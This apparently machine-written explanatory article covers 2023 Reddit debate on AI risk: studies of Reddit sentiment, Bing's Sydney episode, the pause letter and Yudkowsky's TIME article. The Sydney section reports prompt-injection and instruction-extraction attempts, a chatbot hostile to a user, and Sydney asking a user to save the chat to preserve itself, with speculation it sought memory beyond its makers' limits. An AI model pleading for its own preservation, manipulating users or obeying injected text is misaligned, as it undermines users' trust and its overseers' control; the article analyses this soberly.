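# AI risk discussion on Reddit in 2023, from Bing's Sydney to OpenAI's board crisis

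## Who discussed AI on Reddit, and about what

Reddit is a discussion website whose users, most of them under pseudonyms, post links, questions and arguments and reply to one another in comment threads. During 2023, users of its large technology forums began discussing whether advanced AI could endanger humanity, a question that had mostly been left to specialists until then. ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had brought a large new audience to the subject, and a series of public events kept that audience interested. In February, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot behaved erratically with its early testers. In March, the signatories of an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for six months, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for much more drastic measures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural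 networks, left Google in May and warned about the technology. In November, OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

Much of the argument was about existential risk and alignment. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Several research teams have since counted what Reddit users wrote about AI in this period, but none set out to measure talk of existential risk, so their figures on that topic need careful interpretation.

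### Subreddits, moderators and scores

Reddit is divided into subreddits, forums that each cover one subject and have names beginning with r/. In late 2023 the company reported 70 million daily users and 100,000 active subreddits, according to Social Media Today. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's rules, delete posts that break them and ban users, so a post allowed in one subreddit may be deleted from another. Statista's *Number of Reddit Inc. employees and unpaid content moderators* gives about 60,000 daily active moderators at the end of 2023, compared with 2,013 full-time employees.

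Reddit users vote posts and comments up or down. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, and it helps decide how prominently Reddit shows the text, so a comment that does well early reaches more people who can vote for it. The score doesn't show how many people voted or how they split. A comment with 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes has the same score as one with 100 upvotes and no downvotes. The voters are only the people who opened that thread while it was easy to find, and someone who upvotes a joke about robot overlords may only like the joke. A high score is decent evidence of what a thread's voters enjoyed or agreed with, but not of what the public believed.

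### Six forums and the people in them

r/singularity takes its name from the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence and change becomes impossible to predict. Its description of itself, as The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* reproduces it, also takes in human enhancement. Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, put its membership at more than 955,000 by the middle of the year. r/ChatGPT grew faster. It opened on 1 December 2022, the day after the chatbot's launch, and had over 3.5 million members about a year later, according to GadgetGuy. People went there largely to learn how to use the thing.

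r/Futurology is older and broader, a forum for futures studies in which AI competes with energy, medicine and space. r/MachineLearning serves researchers and engineers. For these two, the number of people who had ever started a thread is a better guide to size than membership, since joining takes one click. Mentzer, Price and Singh (2024), in *Analyzing reddit discourse surrounding generative AI*, counted 70,308 such contributors to r/Futurology and 62,966 to r/MachineLearning up to September 2023. r/ChatGPT had collected 54,844 in ten months.

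r/OpenAI is for people who follow the company and use its models. r/bing, for users of Microsoft's search engine, is the worst documented of the six: Mentzer and colleagues left it out of the 41 subreddits they studied, and it is not among the ten for which Qi and colleagues give figures.

r/ControlProblem, a forum specifically about alignment, dates from 2015 but was tiny compared with r/ChatGPT. The data collected for *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) covers more than 2023 and includes 3,434 posts from r/ControlProblem and 402,353 from r/ChatGPT. People who came across alignment on Reddit in 2023 probably did so in a forum about something else.

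Reddit's users are also unrepresentative of the public. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use* found that about one in five US adults used the site in mid-2023. *How Do US Adults Use Social Media?* (Bernard, 2024) reports that 27% of men and 17% of women in the same survey used it. The differences by age and education are larger. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, a table whose totals match Pew's 2021 survey, shows that 36% of adults under 30 used Reddit, compared with 3% of those aged 65 or over, and 26% of college graduates, compared with 9% of people with a high school education or less.

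Bernard also questions the word "use". Many people add "reddit" to a Google search, read an answer and leave. The people who wrote about AI in these forums are a small part of the users Pew counted, and Pew did not survey them separately.

### The Rochester study

Qi and colleagues at the University of Rochester made the most direct attempt to find out what Reddit users were saying about AI in the months after ChatGPT appeared. They searched Reddit through its API for names of products and technologies, such as "AI", "GPT", "OpenAI", "LLM" and "Midjourney", but not for any words about danger. After removing bot posts and duplicates, they had 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, dated 30 November 2022 to 8 June 2023.

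The researchers sorted the comments with BERTopic, a topic model, which is a program that groups texts so that researchers can count what people discuss. BERTopic converts each comment into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, groups comments with similar numbers, and lists the words that distinguish each group. The researchers used those words to name each group, which gave them 232 topics.

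The largest of the ten topics was the consciousness and intelligence of AI, with 1,488 comments. Games and strategy followed with 1,424, then prompt engineering (1,150) and OpenAI and the AI industry (1,112). AI's potential impact on society drew 893 comments, art drew 745, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, drew 701. Job automation was tenth, with 581. Neither extinction nor alignment was among the ten.

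Existential risk was not a large separate topic in this sample. If the model did form a cluster around extinction, it held at most 581 comments, or 1.7% of the sample. But the ten largest topics cover only 29% of the comments, and the model assigned each comment to one topic. A comment arguing that a conscious machine might turn on its makers could be filed under consciousness, and one asking the government to restrain OpenAI could be filed under the AI industry, where "regulation" is one of the defining words. The counts therefore don't show how often existential risk came up within other topics.

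To measure attitudes, the team had GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free ChatGPT, label each comment positive, neutral or negative. Two researchers labelled 200 comments by hand to check the model, which scored an F1 of 0.7 against their labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. For the negative label, for example, precision is the share of comments the model labelled negative that the researchers also labelled negative, and recall is the share of the researchers' negative comments that the model also labelled negative. If the two rates are equal, 0.7 means that the model got about three in ten wrong on each. The researchers also disagreed with each other on some comments; their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.63, where 1 is complete agreement.

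A bigger difficulty is that the label "negative" covers opposing views of AI. One of Qi and colleagues' examples of negative sentiment is a comment that dismisses GPT-4 as a machine that shuffles words, and AI as "just another marketing buzzword". Its writer thinks AI is overrated. Someone terrified of AI would get the same label, though the two would disagree about existential risk.

The table gives the ten subreddits with the most comments. The last column shows which sentiment was more common in each.

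| Subreddit | Comments | Authors | Group assigned by Qi and colleagues | More common sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2,674 | Technical | Positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1,864 | Technical | Negative |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 1,761 | 846 | Technical | Positive |
| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1,020 | Non-technical | Negative |
| r/artificial | 1,259 | 727 | Technical | Negative |
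| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 249 | Technical | Negative |
| r/OpenAI | 1,177 | 736 | Technical | Positive |
| r/wallstreetbets | 1,087 | 740 | Non-technical | Positive |
| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 593 | Technical | Positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 275 | Non-technical | Negative |

The comment counts don't measure how busy each forum was. r/ChatGPT ranks ninth with 853 comments, yet Mentzer and colleagues counted at least 88,069 new threads there by September 2023. One in five comments in the Rochester sample comes from r/singularity, so its users' habits affect every total.

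### Were the technology forums more polarized?

The study's best-known finding is that technical communities were more polarized about AI than others. A University of Rochester news article, *Who is more polarized about AI*, changed the comparison to one between the tech community and the general public. Jiebo Luo, who led the research, attributed the division to commenters' personal knowledge and cited Hinton's pessimism and Altman's optimism as the same split among famous people.

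Qi and colleagues ran the comments from the ten subreddits through LIWC, a program that measures the percentage of a text's words that belong to lists such as "negative emotion". They then compared the average scores of comments from technical forums with those from the other forums. Comments in the technical forums scored 0.102 percentage points higher for negative emotion and 0.056 points higher for positive emotion, or about one extra negative-emotion word per 1,000 words and one extra positive-emotion word per 1,800. The difference in positive emotion was statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest threshold the paper uses. The study found no significant difference in negative tone, a broader measure.

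Averages also cannot show polarization, in which people gather at two poles. The coefficients could be the same whether everyone on a forum wrote a little more excitedly or the forum split into hostile camps.

Qi and colleagues classed r/Futurology as non-technical based on its name and description, and it supplies 46% of the comments in that group. Mentzer and colleagues, who grouped subreddits by how many posters they shared, found r/Futurology and r/singularity in the same cluster, whereas the Rochester comparison puts them in opposite groups. The rest of the non-technical group, which was supposed to represent the general public, consists of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for high-risk stock trading, and r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of a blog that had covered AI risk for years. The technical group includes r/aiwars, a forum for arguments about AI, especially AI art, where 249 people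 wrote all 1,227 comments. Luo attributed the finding to expertise, but the ten subreddits don't include r/MachineLearning, the forum with the most obvious claim to it.

The sentiment labels differed across the seven technical forums, leaning positive in four and negative in three. They leaned opposite ways in r/singularity and r/Futurology, though many of the same people posted in both.

### Two rosier counts

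Other researchers found mostly positive attitudes toward AI on Reddit. For *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit*, published in PLOS ONE, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) collected posts and comments that matched "GPT3", "GPT3.5" or "GPT4" and kept 23,773 of them. They classed 61.6% as positive, 20.8% as negative and 17.6% as neutral, and found no lasting turn against ChatGPT between January and August 2023.

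Two programs score each text from −1 to 1 by looking up individual words in built-in dictionaries, and the researchers take a weighted average. In the code, which Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) published under the same title, any average above zero counts as positive. Before scoring, the code removes common English words using a standard list that includes "no" and "not", so "not good" is scored as "good" and "not dangerous" as "dangerous". The code also counts neutral entries as negative in the day-by-day chart. At the study's overall proportions, nearly half of the entries charted as negative would be neutral.

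Xu and colleagues' chart has more than 300 negative entries on one day in May. They suggest that users resented the limited release of the ChatGPT iPhone app. The study does not consider Hinton's warnings, which also came that month. One of its seven topics covered consciousness, AGI, God and human intelligence, so the sample did include big questions. But the researchers acknowledge that they did not identify what the negative entries were about. Without that, and because people can enjoy ChatGPT while fearing its successors, the 61.6% is not evidence of how users viewed existential risk.

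Mentzer and colleagues studied a far larger set of 5.4 million submissions (posts that start a thread) by 1.2 million users, but it goes back to Reddit's founding in 2005 and includes everything posted to the chosen subreddits. Two-thirds of the submissions come from r/technology, r/science and r/programming, and most of those posts have nothing to do with AI.

Their conclusions about content rest on a much smaller set of 141,988 submissions to eight subreddits about AI tools, nearly three-quarters of them to r/ChatGPT. They modelled only the titles. Most of the 16 resulting topics concern getting started, writing prompts or building software; one is the future of AI, and two are about getting around chatbots' content filters. Average sentiment was barely above neutral, at 0.079 on a scale from −1 to 1. The team concluded from this that Reddit users view AI favourably and that no vocal group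 of critics counters them. That may be true of those eight forums, but the topic modelling excluded r/singularity and r/Futurology, which were in the wider data, and would have missed any argument in the comments under a cheerful title.

*Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics of AI-Related Discourse on Reddit* (Yang, Han and Diesner, 2025) examines 26 AI subreddits from 2005 to early 2023 and measures how widely discussion of each topic spread, how deep the threads went, and how controversial they were. Most of the emerging topics, such as workplace replacement, and most of the returning ones, such as "Civilization and AI", scored higher on at least one of these measures, while fading topics like self-driving cars did not. Volume may therefore be the wrong thing to count, since a question about the fate of civilization can take up few threads and still produce some of the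 longest arguments.

### The dispute over Reddit's data

In 2023 Reddit raised the price of its API and changed its rules for moderators, who protested in June by closing their forums. At least one AI subreddit took part, r/GPT3, which was about OpenAI's language models. Xu and colleagues reproduce a post from it dated 15 June that begins "So, we recently locked down for two days" and gives the API changes as the reason.

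This affected the studies unevenly. The Rochester sample stops on 8 June, a week before that post. Xu and colleagues gathered their material in August, so it lacks anything that users or moderators had deleted by then, and a forum that closed for two days shows a dip in daily counts unrelated to opinions about AI. Mentzer and colleagues took their posts from Pushshift, an outside archive that depended on the kind of access Reddit was restricting, and they do not discuss whether its coverage declined over the summer. None of the three teams estimates how much is missing.

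A larger gap is that none of the three datasets covers the week in November when OpenAI's board fired Altman. The Rochester comments end in June, the PLOS ONE sample in August and Pushshift's posts in September. A later three-year study of r/ChatGPT covers November, but only for that forum.

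## February: Bing's Sydney

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, as a preview with a waiting list (Microsoft, 2023). The chatbot ran on a more powerful OpenAI model than ChatGPT did, and it could search the web during a conversation. Within days, testers had got it to reveal its confidential instructions, which included Microsoft's internal code name for it, Sydney. The public soon used that name for the personality the chatbot showed in long conversations. Testers posted their screenshots to r/bing, where people argued about whether the chatbot was broken, funny, suffering or dangerous.

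### From the launch to the first limits

On 12 February the user Curious_Evolver posted a conversation titled "the customer service of the new bing chat is amazing". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced much of it in *Bing* (2023). The user had asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December, was showing. The chatbot answered that the film was not out yet because its release date was 16 December 2022, but it also gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it said the year was 2022. It then suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, wrote "You have not been a good user", and demanded an apology, which the user could give by clicking a button.

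The next day another user, yaosio, reported accidentally putting Bing into a "depressive state". Yaosio had asked the chatbot to recall their previous conversation. It said it could, but produced an empty box. When yaosio pointed this out, it wrote that something must be wrong with its memory. Asked how that felt, it answered "sad and scared". When yaosio explained that its designers had made it that way, the chatbot wrote, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" According to Know Your Meme, which traces the origins of internet jokes, the post had more than 600 upvotes within a day, and a third user's screenshot of a similar conversation had more than 200. GadgetGuy's *Bing subreddit in meltdown over hilarious AI chat responses* describes another of that week's top posts, in which a user asked the chatbot whether it thought it was sentient and got what the site called an existential crisis.

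GadgetGuy noted that many Reddit users thought the screenshots were fake. Willison decided they were probably real, because they resembled what a technology analyst he trusted had seen in his own sessions and because Curious_Evolver's posting history looked like an ordinary person's.

Journalists were using the screenshots by 14 February, when Pringle (2023) asked Microsoft about the Avatar conversation for *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*. A spokesperson replied that the company expected mistakes during a preview. TechRadar's *Bing users have already broken its new ChatGPT brain* compared yaosio's conversation to a breakdown by HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Reporters soon had material of their own, and on 16 February Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) listed several examples,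 including a declaration of love to Kevin Roose of the New York Times and a claim, almost certainly false, that the chatbot had spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. The coverage brought people to r/bing who had never used the chatbot, and some of those arguing about it said they were still waiting for access.

On 15 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, attributed the chatbot's behaviour to conversations of 15 or more questions. In those, the company wrote, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Some sessions had lasted two hours. On Friday 17 February, the company capped conversations at five turns, each a question and a reply, and users at 50 turns a day. A second Microsoft post with the same main title justified the cap by saying that most people found their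 answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that r/bing users had noticed another restriction, which stopped the chatbot from discussing itself.

That last change probably mattered more than Microsoft implied. The "depressive state" conversation contains five messages from the user in the screenshots yaosio posted, so it would have fitted within the new cap.

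### The chatbot that asked a user to save it

The fullest surviving argument about Sydney on r/bing began with a comment by the user mirobin, which had 171 points and 79 replies in an archived copy. mirobin had been experimenting with prompt injection, giving a chatbot text that makes it disregard its instructions. Bing denied being vulnerable. When mirobin told it to read an Ars Technica article describing a successful attack on it, its replies became very hostile and it ended the chat.

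Mirobin then spent about an hour restarting the conversation and rewording the opening message after each bad reaction. In the version that worked, Mirobin warned the chatbot that the article had upset it in earlier sessions, asked it not to dismiss the article as fake, and assured it that "you shouldn't feel scared or guilty". This time the chatbot read the article, accepted that it might have been hacked, and wrote that it felt "confused and scared".

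At the end of the long exchange that followed, the chatbot told Mirobin that this version of it would cease to exist when the window closed, called them a friend, and asked twice whether they wanted to save the conversation. When Mirobin asked why, the chatbot replied, "I want to preserve this version of me and this version of you." Mirobin called the exchange the most surreal thing they had ever experienced.

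Ars Technica later ran its own test and confirmed that its article provoked hostile replies. The evidence for the friendly ending is text that mirobin pasted into the thread without screenshots, though it closely resembles what yaosio had posted.

### Can a chatbot want anything?

In the most popular reply, which had 45 points, a commenter warned, "It's not 'sad', the damn thing is hacking you." The commenter argued that Bing could not remember one session in the next but could search the web, so if it persuaded users to put conversations where it could find them, it could build up a memory and a personality outside the limits its makers had set.

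This is partly correct, because anything users publish can turn up in a later search and affect what the chatbot writes, as mirobin had just shown with a news article. But the evidence of a plan is weak. When mirobin asked how to save the conversation, the chatbot suggested pasting it into a document, taking a screenshot, or sending either to other people. A system trying to leave itself notes on the web would presumably have suggested a web page. Another commenter, who edited Wikipedia, pointed out that people could corrupt any such memory by publishing false accounts of sessions for the chatbot to find.

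One user denied that the chatbot wanted anything. This user wrote that sad films and novels also "hack" people into feeling sad, and that the chatbot's desire to be saved was part of the fiction. Another user agreed, except that they thought the chatbot did want to respond in a way that had earned good ratings in training, and wanted nothing else. The first user then explained that training happens in at least two stages, which is roughly right.

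A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developers run it through a huge amount of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3, and 0.5 gives about 0.7. A model that keeps this penalty low across a large part of the internet can continue a recipe, an argument between spouses, or a story about a robot that is afraid of being switched off.

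Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller body of material so that it answers questions like an assistant instead of continuing any text. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the training program adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Once the chatbot is in use, an ordinary conversation doesn't change its numbers. It calculates the next token from text that includes the company's instructions, any search results and everything said so far, then adds that token and calculates again.

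This explains much of mirobin's conversation. mirobin had opened by telling the chatbot about fear, guilt and its own past distress, so a frightened reply was a likely continuation. A commenter with 7 points had found the same thing by trying different prompts, which got Bing to play both a relentlessly cheerful anime girl and a sarcastic character who swore. Microsoft described the same effect in its remark about the model copying a user's tone.

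People could only guess why Bing did this so much more than ChatGPT. One commenter, who had no inside information, suspected that Microsoft had released a nearly raw model with much less fine-tuning than ChatGPT. Willison, who had no inside information either, had a similar theory that Microsoft had relied on written instructions where OpenAI had used human ratings.

"It only produces likely text" fairly explains where Sydney's sad words came from, but it doesn't prove that the system has no goals. One user (3 points) objected that wanting means having a preference, and that a system with no preferences could not be trained. Another said they used to think a chatbot couldn't want anything, until they spent "a little (really just a little)" time learning about alignment. Depending on how developers build it, a system could want something in a meaningful sense, and it could be unclear what.

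The user who had called the desires fictional accepted this, but added that the goals training gives a chatbot, or something like goals, need not be the ones it states. If it says it wants cake, it says so because that kind of sentence scored well in training. The same applies when it says it wants to be saved. Even saying that it wants a high score goes a little too far, because training keeps whatever habits happened to score well, and a model can have those habits without aiming at the score. Still, a chatbot's statements about its desires are poor evidence of what its training has made it tend to do, which is a large part of why alignment is difficult.

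Another commenter thought the request for storage might make sense whatever the chatbot's goals were. More memory helps with almost any task, so a system trained to score well could benefit from keeping records of what had worked before. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources. The commenter called the idea "wild speculation" and said it was probably not happening. Someone replied that Bing would not learn to look for its old conversations unless fine-tuning rewarded it for that.

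That reply is right about Bing. Nothing in the conversation indicates that the chatbot was working towards a benefit in a later session, and it gained nothing at the time from giving an answer that was saved. The general argument is better than its score of 1 point suggests. If developers trained a model on long tasks in which keeping notes improved its results, it would learn to keep notes, and it might do so where nobody wanted it to. The user who gave the reply also pointed out that Bing's old output online could influence it without any retraining, and this influence would not require any intention on Bing's part.

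After an odd chatbot conversation, somebody in r/bing asked where to read more about alignment and was referred to the YouTube channel of Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety. The user who had changed their mind also recommended the channel, saying that Miles neither dumbed the subject down nor sensationalised it.

Much of the rest of the thread was about sentience. One user asked whether the idea of recruiting humans as a memory might be a sign of a mind, and suggested that AI companies might be lying about how their products work. That comment ended with a score of 0. Another user distinguished having experiences from abstract reasoning and self-awareness, and said that only the last two could be tested through behaviour.

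In the comment that comes closest to existential risk, a user asked what would happen if a chatbot's output went into a command line instead of a text box, so that it could rewrite code, give itself access to other systems and act on plans it had composed by imitating people. "None of this would make it sentient by the way," the user added. This matters because a system can do damage by carrying out an imitated plan whether or not it feels anything. The comment scored 1 point, which is where Reddit comments start, so other users' votes had made no net difference.

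Scores in this thread are a poor measure of how good the arguments were. The strange story and the most alarming interpretation of it scored highest, and the careful explanations got between 1 and 5 points. The explanations scored low partly because they sit several replies deep, and many readers would have stopped before reaching them.

### "Of course MS lobotomized her"

The 17 February limits angered many early testers. Tangermann's *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI* quotes a Reddit user who wrote after the bad press, "Of course MS lobotomized her". The word "lobotomized" caught on, and people used it for two different complaints.

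The first complaint was about the product. Users on r/bing said that answers had become very short even when they asked for detail, and one developer said the caps made it hard to work through a complex coding problem, as Tangermann reported. These users could object to losing a useful tool without believing anything about the chatbot's inner life.

The second complaint was that Microsoft had altered Sydney. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* found Reddit users prompting the chatbot for signs of its old personality. "Please give us a sign that you're still there, Sydney. We miss you," one wrote. The chatbot treated this as a writing request and offered a version of it as an enthusiastic blog post. A post on a software-testing forum, *Redditors' reactions to the Bing chatbot was ... interesting*, traced r/bing's mood from excitement on 7 February to mourning on the 17th, and attributed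 the mourning to anthropomorphism. *Technically Love* (2026) records that users of the companion app Replika later complained of lobotomies too.

"Lobotomized" is a misleading description of what happened. The caps stopped people from reaching the long conversations where the personality tended to appear, and a separate rule ended discussion of the chatbot's feelings. Neither required Microsoft to remove anything from the model, and some users later brought Sydney back with specially written prompts.

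Some users had sympathized with Bing before the limits. One r/bing user asked others to "stop being so mean to Bing" after seeing people insult it to test its reactions. Another Reddit user, quoted by Document Journal (2023), said posts that drove the chatbot to despair were like "a form of torture porn". A third argued that Bing might really be in the agony it simulated, since nobody definitively understands the roots of consciousness and so nobody could rule out that it had some kind of experience.

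The first part of that argument is hard to refute, but it doesn't establish the second. A model trained on human writing would produce convincing descriptions of agony whether or not it felt any, so the descriptions aren't evidence either way. Expert opinion was against the sympathisers. *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, a paper from later in 2023, says that AI experts and consciousness researchers generally agreed that existing systems were not sentient to any meaningful degree. It also holds developers responsible for users' confusion and argues that a system's design should make clear how people ought to treat it.

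Other users were enjoying themselves, though the same screenshot often drew pity and fear as well as amusement. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* reported that the subreddit was busier than its writer had ever seen it, with fan art among the screenshots, and described a user who had convinced the chatbot that it was talking to another AI called Daniel. In mirobin's thread, people compared Bing to the film *Ex Machina* and the television series *Person of Interest*, in which a machine gets around the nightly deletion of its memory by having people type it back in from paper. One said things were getting "hilariously dangerous" and welcomed AGI anyway. Another was so disturbed by the conversation that they called all AI projects immoral and likened them to slavery.

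A Change.org petition, *#FreeSydney*, collected 1,661 signatures and directed readers to r/bing for examples. Despite its name, it called Microsoft's decision understandable and asked the company to preserve a version of Sydney for the sake of internet history.

Microsoft began to loosen the limits on Tuesday 21 February, to six turns per conversation and 60 a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* said many users had asked for longer chats, and promised a setting for choosing between precise and creative answers. Document Journal suggested that the #FreeSydney movement might have worked. Microsoft's account mentions people who wanted to search more effectively and people who wanted to chat, but not Sydney.

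How the larger AI forums reacted is much less clear. When press reports name a subreddit, it is r/bing, and the response in r/singularity and r/MachineLearning is undocumented. The *‘Bing Sydney AI’ directory*, a collection of links on the writer Gwern's website, includes an r/ChatGPT thread listing the chatbot's rules. The thread shows an interest in how Bing worked, but not whether r/ChatGPT's users found it threatening. The question of machine minds was not confined to r/bing, since consciousness was the largest AI topic in the Rochester sample.

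## March to May: the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article and Hinton's departure

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. Over the next eleven weeks, Reddit users argued over four public warnings about AI: an open letter asking for a pause, Yudkowsky's article in TIME, Hinton's resignation from Google, and a one-sentence statement about extinction signed by hundreds of people. In February, r/bing's users had argued about what a chatbot meant, but much of the argument now was about whether the people giving the warnings, some of them famous, were sincere and knew what they were talking about.

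### The pause letter

The letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, was dated 22 March and drew wide attention on the 28th. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write safety rules for independent experts to oversee. The signatories' worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the first wave of names on 29 March. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

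An r/Futurology post about the letter gained roughly 11,200 upvotes in two days, and a sceptical comment under it gained roughly 4,400, according to Know Your Meme's *Open Letter to Pause AI*. People often upvote a post because they think the news matters, whatever their opinion of it, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. "Sceptical" could also describe either someone who thinks the danger is science fiction or someone who would love a pause but doesn't believe it will happen.

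A poll could therefore find majority support for a pause without contradicting the thread. Pollsters ask a cross-section of the public whether they support a pause, while r/Futurology's voters could upvote a good complaint about Elon Musk without taking a position on one.

Many signatories were sceptics too. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, most of them among the first to sign, and got 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The contributors signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk, but it shows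 that a person could sign the letter and still agree with Reddit users who thought a pause was unrealistic.

On r/singularity, two users discussed what would be lost by a delay under Beepboopbop8's post *My case against the “Pause Giant AI Experiments” open letter*. One wanted to prioritize the lives AI could save. The other replied that nobody can do that without knowing how many lives the technology might end: "Two steps forward, all the steps back: it's conceivable." The first user answered that people already knew an unusual amount about the risks and benefits and should weigh the probable results. The second then posted a long plea, written as if by a language model, for its own "complete eradication", and received a joke about the user's name in reply.

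On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded, a commenter under a copy of his TIME article tried to weigh the benefit of a flight against the risk of dying in a crash. The commenter gave a successful flight a value of 10 and a fatal one a value of −1,000. If x is the probability of surviving, the expected value of flying is 10x − 1,000(1 − x), which is zero when x is about 0.99. With these values, a passenger should fly only if the chance of survival is at least about 99%. If the same values apply to AI, anyone who puts the chance of extinction above about 1% should want to slow down.

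The 1% threshold comes entirely from the commenter's assumption that the loss is a hundred times the gain. The calculation also compares flying with never flying, whereas a pause would only postpone AI's benefits. A pause is worthwhile if the amount it reduces the probability of extinction, multiplied by the loss from extinction, is greater than the loss from waiting. Neither user on r/singularity had an estimate of that reduction, so they could not settle their disagreement.

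### Rivals, enforcement and China

Many people suspected the letter was meant to give OpenAI's competitors time to catch up. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the computer scientist Spinellis argued that a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4 would hold OpenAI at its current level while other companies, many of which employed signatories, improved their own models. Musk did announce his own AI company that July.

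The blogger Zvi, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, doubted that a pause would have this effect, because OpenAI could have kept collecting data, refining GPT-4 and building products on it, then trained a better successor six months later. This answers Spinellis well, but it also makes the pause look rather weak as a safety measure. Zvi accepted that, and supported the letter mainly because he thought laboratories that had paused together once would find it easier to do so again when the danger was greater. The catch-up theory also fits some signatories much better than others. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*, its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both academics who were not selling a chatbot.

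The objection that nobody could enforce a pause was stronger. Benjamin Kuipers, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought that companies would probably not stop, because they did not trust each other to. Zvi responded to this objection by arguing that training is the easiest stage to control, since it is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, while almost anyone can build on a model once it is public. But he granted that governments could enforce a long ban only with very great sacrifices.

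The sceptics' prediction was right. In September, The Guardian (2023) reported that the letter had not produced a pause. Max Tegmark, who had organised it, said he had never expected it to stop the companies, and blamed a "race to the bottom". The signatories had complained about this competition, so the failure supports their account of the problem as well as their critics' doubts about the remedy.

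China came up in *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*, a thread on r/SneerClub, a subreddit devoted to mocking LessWrong and the people around it. One user wrote that China would continue its AI research regardless, so people who wanted to stop were either morons or in favour of surrender. Another replied with a Chinese government statement against cloning human beings, and said that China was "not big on anything they don't think can be effectively controlled". Cloning is an imperfect precedent because it offers much less military and commercial advantage than AI. But it does show that the first user's claim was too strong, since the Chinese government had restricted a technology for its own reasons.

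### "Shut it all down"

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article TIME published on 29 March, he wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human and all other life on Earth to die shortly afterwards. He argued that making a superhuman system safe might take thirty years or more, and that humanity could not learn from a failed first attempt because everyone would be dead. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training.

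He wrote that states should enforce this by being "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster. He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* told readers that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop. The headline has some basis, because he did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But he proposed conventional strikes on data centres. He meant for governments to enforce an international agreement, as they do with some other weapons programmes, and was not inviting individuals to attack anyone.

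That clarification removes only part of the difficulty, because the sentence is about a country outside the agreement, which would be attacked under rules it had never accepted. If that country had nuclear weapons, the strike could start the war that Yudkowsky was prepared to risk. Whether this is reasonable depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is. Someone who shares his near-certainty will find the risk of war tolerable, but someone who puts the danger at a few per cent may well think the risk of war is worse.

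There is no record of how the large technology forums read the airstrike line. In both of the smaller arguments already described, users rejected Yudkowsky's position. The r/singularity user who wanted to save lives with AI said Yudkowsky's view needed "a series of assumptions" that earlier technologies had not borne out. On r/SneerClub, users argued that most of those who later signed the extinction statement would not support his agenda. One hoped that somebody would ignore "Yudkowsky's bunch" and do useful research on the subject.

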